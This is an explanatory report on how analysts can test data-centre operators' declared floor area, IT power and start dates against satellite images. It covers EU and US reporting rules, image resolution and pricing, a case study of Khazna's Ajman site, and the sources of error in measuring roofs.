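# Checking declared data-centre floor area and power capacity with satellite images of buildings

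## What operators declare and what an image can show

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses many computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The companies that operate data centres declare their floor area in square metres and their electrical capacity in megawatts to energy regulators, permitting offices and the public. Most people who rely on these figures cannot enter the buildings to check them. Commercial satellite images are detailed enough for an analyst to measure a roof and count the machinery around it, so an outsider can test part of a declaration without the operator's help. The difficulty is determining how far a declared figure must be from the true one before an image can show that it is false.

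Electrical capacity is of particular interest because it indicates how much computing a site can do. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, calls megawatts one of the most useful proxies for computing capacity, since operators hardly ever publish the performance of their hardware. Proposed international agreements on AI would rely on the same kind of figure.

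In this invented example, an operator declares items that European Union law asks for. The data centre began operating in March 2025. Its total floor area is 20,000 square metres, including 8,000 square metres of computer rooms, and the equipment installed in those rooms has a power demand of 24 megawatts (MW). With a good image, an analyst can estimate the total floor area by measuring the roof and working out the number of storeys. The image cannot show the computer rooms or the equipment inside them, although the cooling machinery outside gives some indication of the power demand. A series of images can show when the roof went on and when the cooling units arrived, but not when the data centre first handled a customer's data.

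### The parts of a data centre

Electricity usually reaches a data centre from the grid at high voltage, and a large site has its own substation to lower the voltage. A central distributor then feeds everything else on the site. If the grid fails, batteries known as an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load for the first few minutes, then diesel generators take over. Pilz and Heim estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the power goes to the computing hardware and 10 to 30 per cent to cooling, with a small remainder for security, the control room and maintenance.

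A data hall is a building or large room that houses racks of servers. Almost all the power that enters it turns into heat. Air or water carries the heat out to chillers, which pass it to the outside air, or to cooling towers, which shed it by evaporating water.

Much of this equipment stands outdoors, though racks and internal wiring are always out of sight. Epoch AI's *Methodology* documents a public database of AI data centres that the research group compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch's analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. The generators stand in a row along the building's side. The substation is nearby, and in the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China, a rectangular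 building often covers the substation, leaving only the cables visible. The standard buildings of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, have no obvious fans outside.

### Definitions of area and power

A building's footprint is its outline on the ground and the area inside it. In satellite images, the roof outline usually has to be used instead. Gross floor area is the total area of all storeys, and computer-room floor area is the part of that total that holds servers and the equipment that directly supports them.

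IT power is the maximum power available to servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, electrical losses and everything else on the site. Dividing facility power capacity by IT power capacity gives the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over a period, normally a year. Epoch's analysts expect peak PUE to be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because hot summer days require more cooling.

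The invented data centre shows how these quantities connect. Suppose it is a box 100 metres by 100 metres with two storeys. The footprint is 10,000 m², the gross floor area 20,000 m², and the computer rooms, at 8,000 m², fill 40 per cent of the gross area. Suppose too that the servers use everything the building can supply, so that IT power is 24 MW. Where Epoch's analysts have nothing better to go on, they assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Facility power is then 28.8 MW or 33.6 MW, depending on who runs the place. (Pilz and Heim's shares point to much the same range: hardware that takes 90 per cent of the power implies a ratio of 1.11, and hardware that takes 70 per cent implies 1.43.)

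Power density is power capacity divided by floor area, and a building has several power densities because both quantities can be measured in more than one way. Dividing this building's 24 MW of IT power by its 20,000 m² of gross floor area gives 1.2 kW/m². Dividing its 33.6 MW of facility power by its 8,000 m² of computer room gives 4.2 kW/m². Both figures are correct, but the second is 3.5 times the first. An analyst who multiplies one kind of density by another kind of area can therefore find a false discrepancy of that size in an honest declaration.

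Pilz and Heim found that the data-centre industry has few standard definitions and that companies bend many terms for marketing purposes. Estimates of a site's power capacity can vary even when analysts read the evidence carefully. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle are developing, Epoch's analysts gathered six indications of capacity, some from direct reports and some from their own models of cooling equipment and chips. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, with the highest 37 per cent above the lowest, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. For comparison, Pilz and Heim had put a typical newly built data centre at about 20 MW in 2023.

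### The European Union's reporting scheme

The EU has the most explicit declaration rules. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive obliges member states to make operators disclose information about their data centres, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies which figures to report and how to calculate them. Operators must report on any data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, the second by 15 May 2025, and later ones by 15 May each year. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so an image taken on the day of filing may show a site that has since changed.

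Each report covers one data centre, which may be a single structure or a group of structures. If a campus has several data centres, the operator of each files a separate report. An analyst who adds up the area of every roof on the campus may therefore be comparing the total with only one of several declarations. In a colocation data centre, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the operator may collect figures from those customers through an anonymous internal channel, so an error in the report may have come from a customer.

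In the regulation, total floor area covers all floors of the structure or structures that make up the data centre. This gross floor area is the declared quantity closest to anything visible from above. But if the building has a different main purpose, such as an office block that contains a data centre, the operator counts only the computer rooms and the space for the equipment they need. If that equipment also serves the rest of the building, the operator counts a share of its floor area that reflects the rated power of the computer rooms. The roof of such a building could therefore be many times larger than the floor area an operator honestly declares. The regulation does not specify whether to measure to the inner or outer face of the walls, or whether a generator enclosure in the yard counts as a structure.

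Computer-room floor area is the space that accommodates data processing, storage and telecommunication equipment. The operator reports it separately, in square metres.

Power is trickier. Operators must normally report the installed IT power demand, which is the sum of the nominal power demands of the equipment installed in the computer rooms. This differs from IT power as defined above. The rated IT load is the regulation's term for the maximum load that the building's power distribution and cooling can support. Operators may report the rated load only if they cannot determine the installed demand, and they must indicate which figure they used.

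Suppose the building with 24 MW of capacity has only 10 MW of servers in it. The operator truthfully declares 10 MW, but an analyst working from images might estimate 24 MW, because the chillers outside are sized for a full building. Both figures are correct, since the first measures the installed servers and the second measures the building's capacity.

If the installed demand changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, which may not match the site on the day of an image. For example, if a site had 6 MW of equipment from January to June and 24 MW from July to December, the operator would declare the time-weighted average of 15 MW. An image from that year would show the site with either 6 MW or 24 MW of equipment.

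The list of declared figures does not include facility power capacity. Operators report the annual energy use of the whole data centre and of its IT equipment, both in kilowatt-hours, and dividing the total by the IT figure gives the PUE. Dividing the total by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the site's average power draw, which is below its capacity unless the servers run at full load all year. Operators also report the level of redundancy in their electrical and cooling systems, meaning how many spare components they keep, but a spare chiller looks the same as a working one in a satellite image.

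### Who can read the EU figures, and who checks them

Under the directive, operators themselves are to publish the information listed in its Annex VII, including floor area and installed power, except for anything the law protects as a trade or business secret. In the European database, each member state can read the reports from its own territory and the Commission can read all of them, but both must keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. The public sees only totals and averages from the database, by country and for the Union, which the Commission presents on an online dashboard. These include the number of data centres, their distribution over five size categories, total installed IT power, total energy and water consumption, and average PUE, but nothing on floor area.

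An official with access to the database is best placed to compare a declaration with an image. The report gives the data centre's location only as a municipality code, so the official has to find the building using the data centre's name and the contact details of its owner and operator.

The 2024 regulation makes no provision for audits or site visits. Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which would help an inspector retrace metered energy but does little for checking floor area. A March 2026 draft of the next stage, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), describes somewhat more checking. According to its recitals, national authorities can use the database to verify which data centres have reported and how good the reports are, and the database should run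 logical checks that warn users about apparent errors. Such checks can catch a computer room listed as larger than its building, but they miss wrong figures that are consistent with each other.

The March draft would also let member states carry out market surveillance before they confirm that each year's reporting is complete. It would exempt data centres that exclusively support defence and civil protection. It includes certification or auditing of the data only as a possibility for a later review. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the law firm's account of the revised draft of 2 July, puts that review at the end of 2028.

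The main purpose of the new rules is a public label for each data centre, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The label would give the public its first official information about individual sites, but it would omit exact power and floor area, the figures an analyst most wants. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), which accompany the March draft, list what the label would show: the data centre's name, type, operator, location, date of entry into operation and size category. The top size category is anything above 10 MW, so it would include both a 24 MW site and a 240 MW site. The draft also replaces the municipality code with the code of a wider statistical region, typically with between 150,000 and 800,000 people.

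The European Commission published the final text of its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that day that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, and that the Commission expected the first labels in 2027. Minimum performance standards may follow. *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from the EU energy information service ManagEnergy, gives the second quarter of 2027 as the planned date for that proposal. If efficiency grades decide which data centres can win public contracts or cheap finance, operators will have more reason to make their figures look better than they did when the reports were used only for statistics.

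Member states can run their own registers, which pass the reports on to the European database. Germany created one through its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. As passed, the act covered data centres with a non-redundant connected load of 300 kilowatts or more. This threshold is lower than the EU's and uses a different measure of size, since connected load describes the power supply to the site rather than the servers inside.

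### Permits and surveys in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart yet, but it has many local permits, a lot of them in public online databases. Data-centre companies typically need building, water and air-quality permits, and Epoch's analysts find that the application files often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Blueprints can settle questions about storeys and interior rooms that no image can.

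Air-quality permits regulate pollution from diesel generators. Analysts can use the number of generators listed in a permit and the power of each to estimate a site's peak power, because companies often size their backup supply to carry the whole site at its peak. However, Epoch's analysts warn that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres.

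A permit may also give a quantity from which power can be estimated. For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, a permit document gives a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the usual conversions of 3 gallons per minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton, the cooling towers can remove about 212 MW of heat. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so IT power is at most about 212 MW and facility power is at least that much.

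All of this describes what a company intends to build. Plans can shrink, grow or stall, and local governments differ in how they publish permits. A mismatch between an old permit and a new image is therefore weak evidence of a false declaration.

On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, an estimated 1,400 respondents. The first round, in 2027, would collect data for the previous year. The agency would ask about energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could well include floor area, but the notice does not list the questions or specify whether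 answering would be compulsory. In March 2026 the agency launched three voluntary pilots, in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, which covered site characteristics, server metrics and cooling systems. Comments on the full survey close on 26 January 2027.

The EIA would publish only aggregates, as the EU database does, so outsiders will not get a site-by-site list to check. Its threshold also uses a different quantity from the EU's, so a hall built for 1.5 MW that holds 400 kW of servers would fall within the American survey but outside the European scheme. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese outlet's summary of a report on the legal news site JD Supra, the American definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. If the final form treats such a campus as one facility, the same buildings could produce one declaration in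 Virginia and four in Ireland.

### What the AI laws ask for

None of the main AI statutes requires anyone to declare a data centre's floor area or power capacity. The EU AI Act comes nearest, requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to document the computing resources used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Those figures describe a model, which may have been trained at several sites, so they don't identify a building for an analyst to measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. For now, declarations of area and power come from energy law, local permits and voluntary company announcements.

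The table sorts these declared quantities by what an overhead image can show about them. "Indirectly" means the analyst needs an assumption or a model to estimate the quantity from the image.

| Declared quantity | Typical source | Visible in an image? | Main limit on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | EU database, permits | Directly | A municipal or regional code leaves the analyst to find the building |
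| Start of operation | EU database | Indirectly | Images show construction and equipment, not the start of service |
| Building footprint | Building permits | Directly | The roof outline stands in for the walls |
| Gross floor area | EU database, building permits | Indirectly | Requires the number of storeys; partial use of a building breaks the link |
| Computer-room floor area | EU database | Not at all | Interior walls are hidden |
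| Installed IT power demand | EU database | Indirectly, as a rough ceiling | A half-empty hall can have a full set of chillers |
| Rated IT load or IT design capacity | EU database (fallback), proposed EIA survey | Indirectly | Depends on a model of the cooling equipment; spare units inflate the estimate |
| Facility power | Company statements | Indirectly | Requires a peak PUE, or a reading of the substation and generators |
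| Number of backup generators | Air-quality permits | Directly, if they stand outdoors | Later phases may not yet be in place |
| Power of each generator | Air-quality permits | Indirectly | The size of the housing is only a guide |
| Annual energy use and PUE | EU database | Not at all | Only meters record them |
| Redundancy level | EU database | Not at all | Spare and working units look alike |

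## Choosing and dating the images

To test a declaration, an analyst needs a sufficiently detailed image from the right date. Free images can show whether a building exists and roughly when its roof went on. Counting the cooling fans requires much sharper images. These usually cost money, and some companies will not currently sell images of parts of the Middle East.

### Resolution

Ground sampling distance is the width on the ground of one image pixel. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites take images with 10-metre pixels, and anyone can download them for free. The invented data centre from the previous section, 100 metres by 100 metres, would fill 100 of those pixels. That is enough to see when builders cleared the land and when a large roof appeared, and Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 for both. The same roof would fill 40,000 pixels in an image with 50 cm pixels and about 111,000 in one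 with 30 cm pixels.

An object has to span several pixels to be recognisable. Each fan on the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site is 5.5 metres across, which is about half a Sentinel-2 pixel, 11 pixels at 50 cm resolution and 18 at 30 cm. Chiller fans are much smaller. One a metre across spans two pixels at 50 cm and about three at 30 cm, so a row of them can blur into a grey strip.

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, an imagery analyst finds that a resolution of 50 cm is enough to identify the main features of a large data centre, such as halls, substations and backup generators, but that chiller fans generally become distinct only in images finer than 30 cm. Epoch AI says that counting fans requires 30 cm or finer, so 30 cm is probably borderline for the smallest ones. Epoch's analysts counted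 24 fans on each chiller in Abilene in an aerial photograph from the company Vexcel.

An image can contain less detail than its advertised pixel size suggests. Satellites record their finest detail in black and white. A 30 cm image in the price list of the US reseller LandInfo (2026) has colour pixels 1.2 metres wide, so a slight colour difference between two neighbouring rooftop units may not be real. LandInfo also lists "HD15" images, which software produces from a 30 cm original. They look smoother, but the satellite recorded nothing finer than 30 cm.

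### Viewing angle, revisit time and cloud

Off-nadir angle is the angle between the satellite's line of sight and the vertical. A satellite can tilt to photograph a site it does not fly directly over. The more it tilts, the more ground each pixel covers and the further the roof seems to shift from the base of the walls, which distorts measurements of the building. LandInfo sets a standard limit of 20 degrees for new images from Vantor (formerly Maxar) and charges an extra $2 per square kilometre for a limit of 15 degrees.

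Revisit time is the interval between a satellite's opportunities to photograph the same place. Sentinel-2's is about five days. Commercial satellites get more opportunities by tilting, so a customer who insists on a near-vertical view may wait longer. FAS finds that commercial satellites pass often enough for a buyer to obtain images of any site, though cloud is a serious obstacle in rainy regions.

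Sellers usually express cloud cover as a share of the whole image, which is a poor guide to whether cloud hides a single building. Under LandInfo's standard terms, a new Vantor image can be up to 15 per cent cloud. On the minimum order of 25 km², that allows 3.75 km² of cloud, 375 times the area of the invented data centre's roof. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent raises the base price of a 30 cm image from $32.50 to $52.50 per square kilometre.

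Buyers can preview an existing image before buying it. Bellingcat's *Apollo Mapping*, a guide for investigators to the reseller of that name, says the low-resolution preview is typically enough to rule out heavy cloud. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) describes a script that searches a 30-day window of free Sentinel-2 images for one with little cloud, and fetches another from a year earlier. The think tank used it to compare an Amazon site in November 2024 and November 2025. The selected image can be weeks away from the requested date, so anyone using such a script should record the image's actual date.

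### Archive images, new images and prices

Companies sell archive images, which they have already taken, and new images taken to order, which is called tasking. Checking a past year, such as the one an EU report covers, requires archive images. FAS notes that older images are also easier for the public to obtain. Google Earth shows many of them free, but the user cannot choose the date or the resolution.

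The minimum order often matters more than the price per square kilometre. A building with a one-hectare roof takes up 1/2,500 of a 25 km² order, but the customer pays for all of it. The table gives the cost of the smallest possible order at LandInfo's January 2026 prices and at the August 2025 prices in *Pricing* (2025) from SkyFi, an online image marketplace.

| Pixel width | Source | Smallest archive order | Smallest new order |
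|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 | Free | Not available |
| 1.5 m | SPOT, through LandInfo | $62.50 | $350 |
| 50 cm | Vantor, through LandInfo | $375 | $625 |
| 31–50 cm | SkyFi | $40 | $300 |
| 30 cm | Vantor, through LandInfo | $637.50 | $812.50 |
| 30 cm | Airbus Pléiades Neo, through LandInfo | $562.50 | $3,250 |
| 16–30 cm | SkyFi | $112.50–175 | $750 |
| 7.5–10 cm | SkyFi | $100–115 | Not available |

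SkyFi is cheaper for archive images largely because its minimum orders are small, at 5 km² for most images and 1 km² for the sharpest. Surcharges can raise prices considerably. A rush order for a new 30 cm satellite image from SkyFi costs $2,125 instead of $750, and LandInfo charges 80 per cent more for Vantor's new and recent 30 cm images of some high-demand places.

Twelve monthly archive images at 30 cm resolution from Vantor would cost $7,650 through LandInfo. A cheaper approach is to follow the site in Sentinel-2 images, find the weeks in which something changed, and buy one or two sharp images from around then.

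### Limits on what companies will sell

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the California company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region from 9 March onward. According to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026), the company said the US government had asked all providers of satellite images to do the same. Planet Labs made exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but the company set its own limits on who could order new images or buy existing ones in parts of the region.

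The restrictions have since loosened but not ended. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet Labs was restoring its Middle East images. In October, Apollo Mapping told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the no-go zones of the previous six months, which had included some places in Europe and North America, had shrunk significantly. But in early December companies were still restricting images of the Middle East at the government's request, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

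Analysts can use European or Chinese images to get around an American restriction, though they may lose detail. Sentinel-2 images are free and come from a European civil programme. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, recounts how the Washington Post used them to check 109 satellite pictures of damaged US bases that Iranian media had published. Chinese companies sell sharper images. Bellingcat's guide lists Jilin-1 images at around $6 per square kilometre for 70 cm pixels, which would be fine enough to outline a large roof but too coarse to show small fans.

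### Radar

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. For a site in a rainy region, radar may be the only way to find out whether a building was standing in a particular month. SkyFi sells radar images from the company Umbra, each covering 5 by 5 km, for $675 at a resolution of 0.51 to 1 metre and $3,250 at 25 cm. Archive images from another company, ICEYE, cost $450. Resolution is still improving, and an ICEYE satellite announced in November is built for 11 cm (Jewett, 2026, *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*).

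Radar images are harder to interpret than photographs. They have no natural colour, interference between echoes makes surfaces look grainy, and tall structures appear to lean towards the satellite. Averaging several "looks" at a scene reduces the grain but costs more. The 25 cm Umbra image costs $4,050 with two looks. Radar is therefore better for showing that a large structure exists than for counting the equipment on it. FAS leaves the use of radar on data centres to future research.

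### Construction stages and dates

An old image can make an honest declaration look false. The operator of the invented data centre declared that the site began operating in March 2025. If the newest image on a free map service dates from October 2024 and shows a bare steel frame, the operator may be telling the truth, because the builders had five months to finish. An image from April 2025 that showed no roof would be strong evidence against the declaration.

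Conversely, if the operator adds a hall in the summer of 2026, an image from that autumn will make accurate figures for 2025 look too low.

Free map services can show images that are more than a year old. In July 2024, the Memphis electricity utility marked substations for xAI's Colossus data centre on a Google Earth image from April 2023.

FAS divides construction into eight stages that an analyst can track:

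1. site clearing
2. data-hall planning
3. foundations
4. steel framing
5. roofing
6. cladding
7. cooling equipment and substations
8. commissioning

Clearing and roofing are the easiest stages to date, since both change the appearance of a large area and are visible at 10-metre resolution. Cladding covers the walls, which are barely visible in images taken from directly above. Commissioning, when engineers test the installed systems, leaves little trace outside. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out when a site starts operating.

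FAS suggests that an analyst could use images of a hall's exposed foundations to estimate how many rows of racks it will hold, which would help estimate capacity. Once the roof is on, only archive images can show the foundations.

Two images, one taken before an event and one after, show the period in which it happened. If there is no roof on 1 June and a complete one on 1 August, the builders finished it between those dates, and a declared completion date of 10 July is consistent with both images. Cloudy months lengthen this period because they leave fewer usable images.

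Large sites open in stages, and companies do not always say how much of a site will be running at a given time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and the whole site would be operating by September 2027. An image taken between those dates could show much less equipment than the site's declared final capacity implies.

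### The Ajman data centre

Khazna Data Centers announced a new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, on 15 October 2024. The announcement, which the Emirati technology company G42 (2024) also published, described a 100,000 m² facility with 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. Khazna said that it had already broken ground and was on track to finish in 15 months, and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from the announcement would be January 2026, so the two dates agree only if Khazna was counting from about June 2024 or planned to open some halls before the rest were ready.

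The analyst at FAS compared Khazna's statements with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2. On 3 May 2024 the site had two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, a Sentinel-2 image showed the outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed ground. A sharper image from 16 November showed that the line was the start of a paved road. Khazna's claim to have broken ground was therefore accurate, and a free image with 10-metre pixels was enough to support it.

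On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete and that the first phase of the project was due to finish in December 2026. Two trade publications, Gulf Construction and MEED, repeated both claims. But an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished and much of the eastern part was still bare ground. FAS concludes from this that the steel could not have been complete.

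The image was taken 18 days before the claim, so it leaves some room for doubt, but later images leave much less. Those from 28 May and 10 June show pale material, probably concrete slabs, being laid over a dark foundation layer. On 22 August, four months after Khazna's statement, the metal framing was only nearing completion and foundation material was still exposed at the eastern end.

The FAS analyst notes that Khazna may have meant something other than the thin metal supports visible on top of the foundations. Khazna also mentioned the steel in the same sentence as the "initial project phase", which may cover only part of the building. The images are good evidence that the frame of the whole building was unfinished in April, but whether Khazna's statement was false depends on which steel it meant.

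The 2025 opening date is easier to judge, because the frame was still incomplete in late August and the data centre could not plausibly have been operating by the end of September. A Sentinel-2 image from 13 November showed significant progress on the roof. Khazna's date was a forecast, so missing it does not prove that the company was dishonest in October 2024. FAS calls the schedule aggressive, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and considers December 2026 much more realistic.

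FAS used the images to check the dates but did not test the declared area or power. It describes the 100,000 m² as a footprint, but the announcement says only "100k SQM facility", which could also mean gross floor area or the size of the plot. The power figure is clearer, because Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE* describes each hall as having 5 MW of IT capacity. The Uptime Institute's certificate covers the design documents, so it does not show what Khazna has built.

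Checking the December 2026 date will require an image from the end of that month or later, sharp enough to show whether the cooling equipment is in place. If American companies' restrictions cover Ajman then, the analyst may have to buy the image elsewhere.

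## Measuring floor area from a building outline

With a suitable image, an analyst can estimate floor area by measuring the roof, treating its outline as the building's footprint and multiplying the footprint by the number of storeys. Measuring the roof is more reliable than counting the storeys. Placing every edge of a large roof half a metre too far out adds about 1.5 per cent to its area, whereas mistaking a two-storey building for a single-storey one halves the estimated floor area.

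The example in this section is a flat-roofed rectangular building 200 m long, 102 m wide and 12 m high. Its footprint is 20,400 m², about twice that of the invented data centre in the previous sections. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure as the median building area of 403 American hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that serve the biggest cloud companies. The middle half measured between 13,900 and 29,300 m².

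### Terrain and viewing angle

Satellites rarely photograph the ground from directly overhead, so hills and rooftops appear slightly out of place in their images. Orthorectification software corrects this by using the satellite's position and a terrain model to move each pixel to its proper place on a map.

An error in the terrain model shifts the mapped position of the ground by the height error times the tangent of the viewing angle. If the model is 5 m too high throughout, a building in an image taken 25 degrees off-nadir appears 2.3 m out of place. Its measured area changes only if the height error varies across the site, which can happen when builders level a slope that the terrain model still contains. If the error is 5 m at one end of a 200 m building and zero at the other, the measured length could be wrong by 2.3 m, or 1.2 per cent.

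Terrain models usually describe bare ground, so a roof still leans away from the satellite after the correction. The lean is the building's height times the tangent of the off-nadir angle. For a 12 m wall at 25 degrees, that is 12 × 0.466, or 5.6 m. (The angle should be the one at the building. The angle at the satellite, which sellers sometimes quote instead, is two or three degrees smaller because the Earth is curved.)

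If the building leans at right angles to its long side, the image shows a strip of wall 200 m long and 5.6 m wide. Counting this strip as roof adds 1,119 m², or 5.5 per cent. If the building leans towards a corner, two walls are visible and the excess can reach 6.2 per cent. At 20 degrees, LandInfo's standard limit for new Vantor images, counting the long wall as roof adds 4.3 per cent, and at 15 degrees it adds 3.2 per cent.

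Tracing only the roof avoids the problem, because the lean moves a flat roof without changing its size. The outline is then 5.6 m away from the true footprint, which matters if the analyst wants to compare it with a property boundary or an existing map. In *ObliCity* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), annotators correct this by hand. They draw the roof, then drag the outline down along the visible walls until its edge meets the ground. Software can also predict the shift. *LoDEOT* (2026) has an average error of 5.23 pixels on a set of Chinese city images, or about 1.6 to 2.6 m at their resolution of 30 to 50 cm. *DragOSM* (2025) moves an old map outline to fit a new image.

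Some annotators include visible façades in a building's outline, as they did for the 1.49 million hand-drawn buildings that *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses to test maps. A model trained on outlines like these would learn to count walls as part of the building.

### Tracing by hand or with a model

Tracing a rectangular roof by hand takes four clicks, one on each corner. According to Element 84, a geospatial software company, an accurate outline typically requires images with a resolution of about 50 cm or finer. Hand tracing becomes slow only with thousands of buildings, and then a trained model can do most of the drawing.

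A sample project from Microsoft illustrates the usual steps. It trains a neural network on images of Las Vegas, with 31 cm pixels, to label each pixel as background, building interior or building boundary. The software then relabels the boundary pixels as background to separate neighbouring buildings, and converts each remaining cluster of connected pixels into a polygon. It discards clusters below a minimum size, which worked best at about 200 pixels, or 19 m². Removing the boundary can also reduce a building's measured area. If the boundary were one pixel wide and just inside the walls, removing it would reduce the example building's area by 0.9 per cent.

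The resulting polygon has jagged edges because it follows the pixels. In *GeoAI-Based Post-Segmentation Quality Validation of Building Footprints via Spatial Feature Engineering*, Chowdhury, Tuli and colleagues (2026) straighten their polygons into right angles with a tolerance of 2 m. Moving one long edge of the example by the full 2 m would change its area by 400 m², or 2 per cent.

Straightening makes an outline look more trustworthy, but Chowdhury and colleagues warn that it does not separate merged buildings, join fragments or restore missing parts. One of their checks calculates how much of its smallest enclosing rectangle an outline fills. If a model missed a 40 by 30 m corner of the example building, the outline would fill only 94 per cent of the rectangle, and the analyst would have reason to recheck the image. Some newer models, such as *PolyBuild* (2026), predict polygons directly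 instead of converting pixels to outlines, but their polygons still need to be checked.

Large roofs can be difficult for models. *Microsoft's 2026 Global ML Building Footprints* (Litwintschik, 2026) shows large buildings that Microsoft's software only partly detected. It also shows six or more Albanian apartment blocks that the software merged into one outline, walls included. The partial outlines may arise because models process images in small tiles. Chowdhury and colleagues trained their model on tiles 38 m wide, and the example roof has about 14 times the area of one tile. A tile from the middle of the roof would contain no edges and could easily be mistaken for a car park.

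Hand tracing is usually better than a model for checking a single declaration. Two people can trace the roof separately and compare their results. A model is more useful for screening a whole region.

Edge errors matter most when they are all outward or all inward, as when blurred edges make the whole roof look larger. The table shows the effect on the example when all four edges are wrong by the same distance. Each distance is the ground width of one pixel in a common type of image.

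| Error at every edge | One pixel of | If the outline is too large | If it is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | A 50 cm commercial image | +1.5% | −1.5% |
| 3 m | A PlanetScope image from Planet Labs | +9.1% | −8.7% |
| 10 m | A Sentinel-2 image | +31.6% | −27.6% |

If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error of 0.5 m per edge changes the area by about 0.8 per cent. The same error changes a smaller building's area by a larger percentage. For the earlier data centre, which is 100 m by 100 m, drawing every edge 0.5 m too far out adds 2 per cent.

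### Map projection

Software can calculate the wrong area from an outline with correct coordinates. Web Mercator, the projection behind most online maps, enlarges everything away from the equator. It stretches length and width by roughly 1 divided by the cosine of the latitude, so it multiplies areas by the square of that number. At 39 degrees north, in northern Virginia, the example would measure about 33,800 m² instead of 20,400 m², an error of 66 per cent. In Dublin it would measure about 57,000 m².

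An analyst who knows about this error can easily avoid it. Lahrichi and colleagues list GlobalBuildingAtlas, one of the main global building maps, as distributed in Web Mercator. They list Overture Maps, another of the main maps, as using degrees of latitude and longitude, which software must convert before it can report square metres. Guidi and colleagues calculated geodesic areas, which are areas on the curved surface of the Earth. In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) converted outlines to the local zone of the UTM system, which divides the world into narrow strips and projects each one separately. Within a zone, the area error is at most about 0.2 per cent.

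### Ready-made maps

Several free maps contain outlines of more than a billion buildings. They save work, but the images they are based on are often too old to show recent data centres. The table combines dates and coverage from Balogun and colleagues, Google, *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Global OpenBuildingMap* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Map | Coverage | Date of the underlying images | Updates |
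|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | Best in Europe and parts of North America | Varies by building, often unknown | Continuous, by volunteers |
| Microsoft | Most of the world except China | 2014–2023 in an earlier edition | Rebuilt in January 2026 |
| Google Open Buildings | Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean | Up to 2021 | Now in its third version |
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | Global | Mainly 2019 | None planned; released 2025 |
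| 3D-GloBFP | Global | Mainly 2020 | None planned; released 2025 |
| Overture Maps | Global | Mixed | Monthly |

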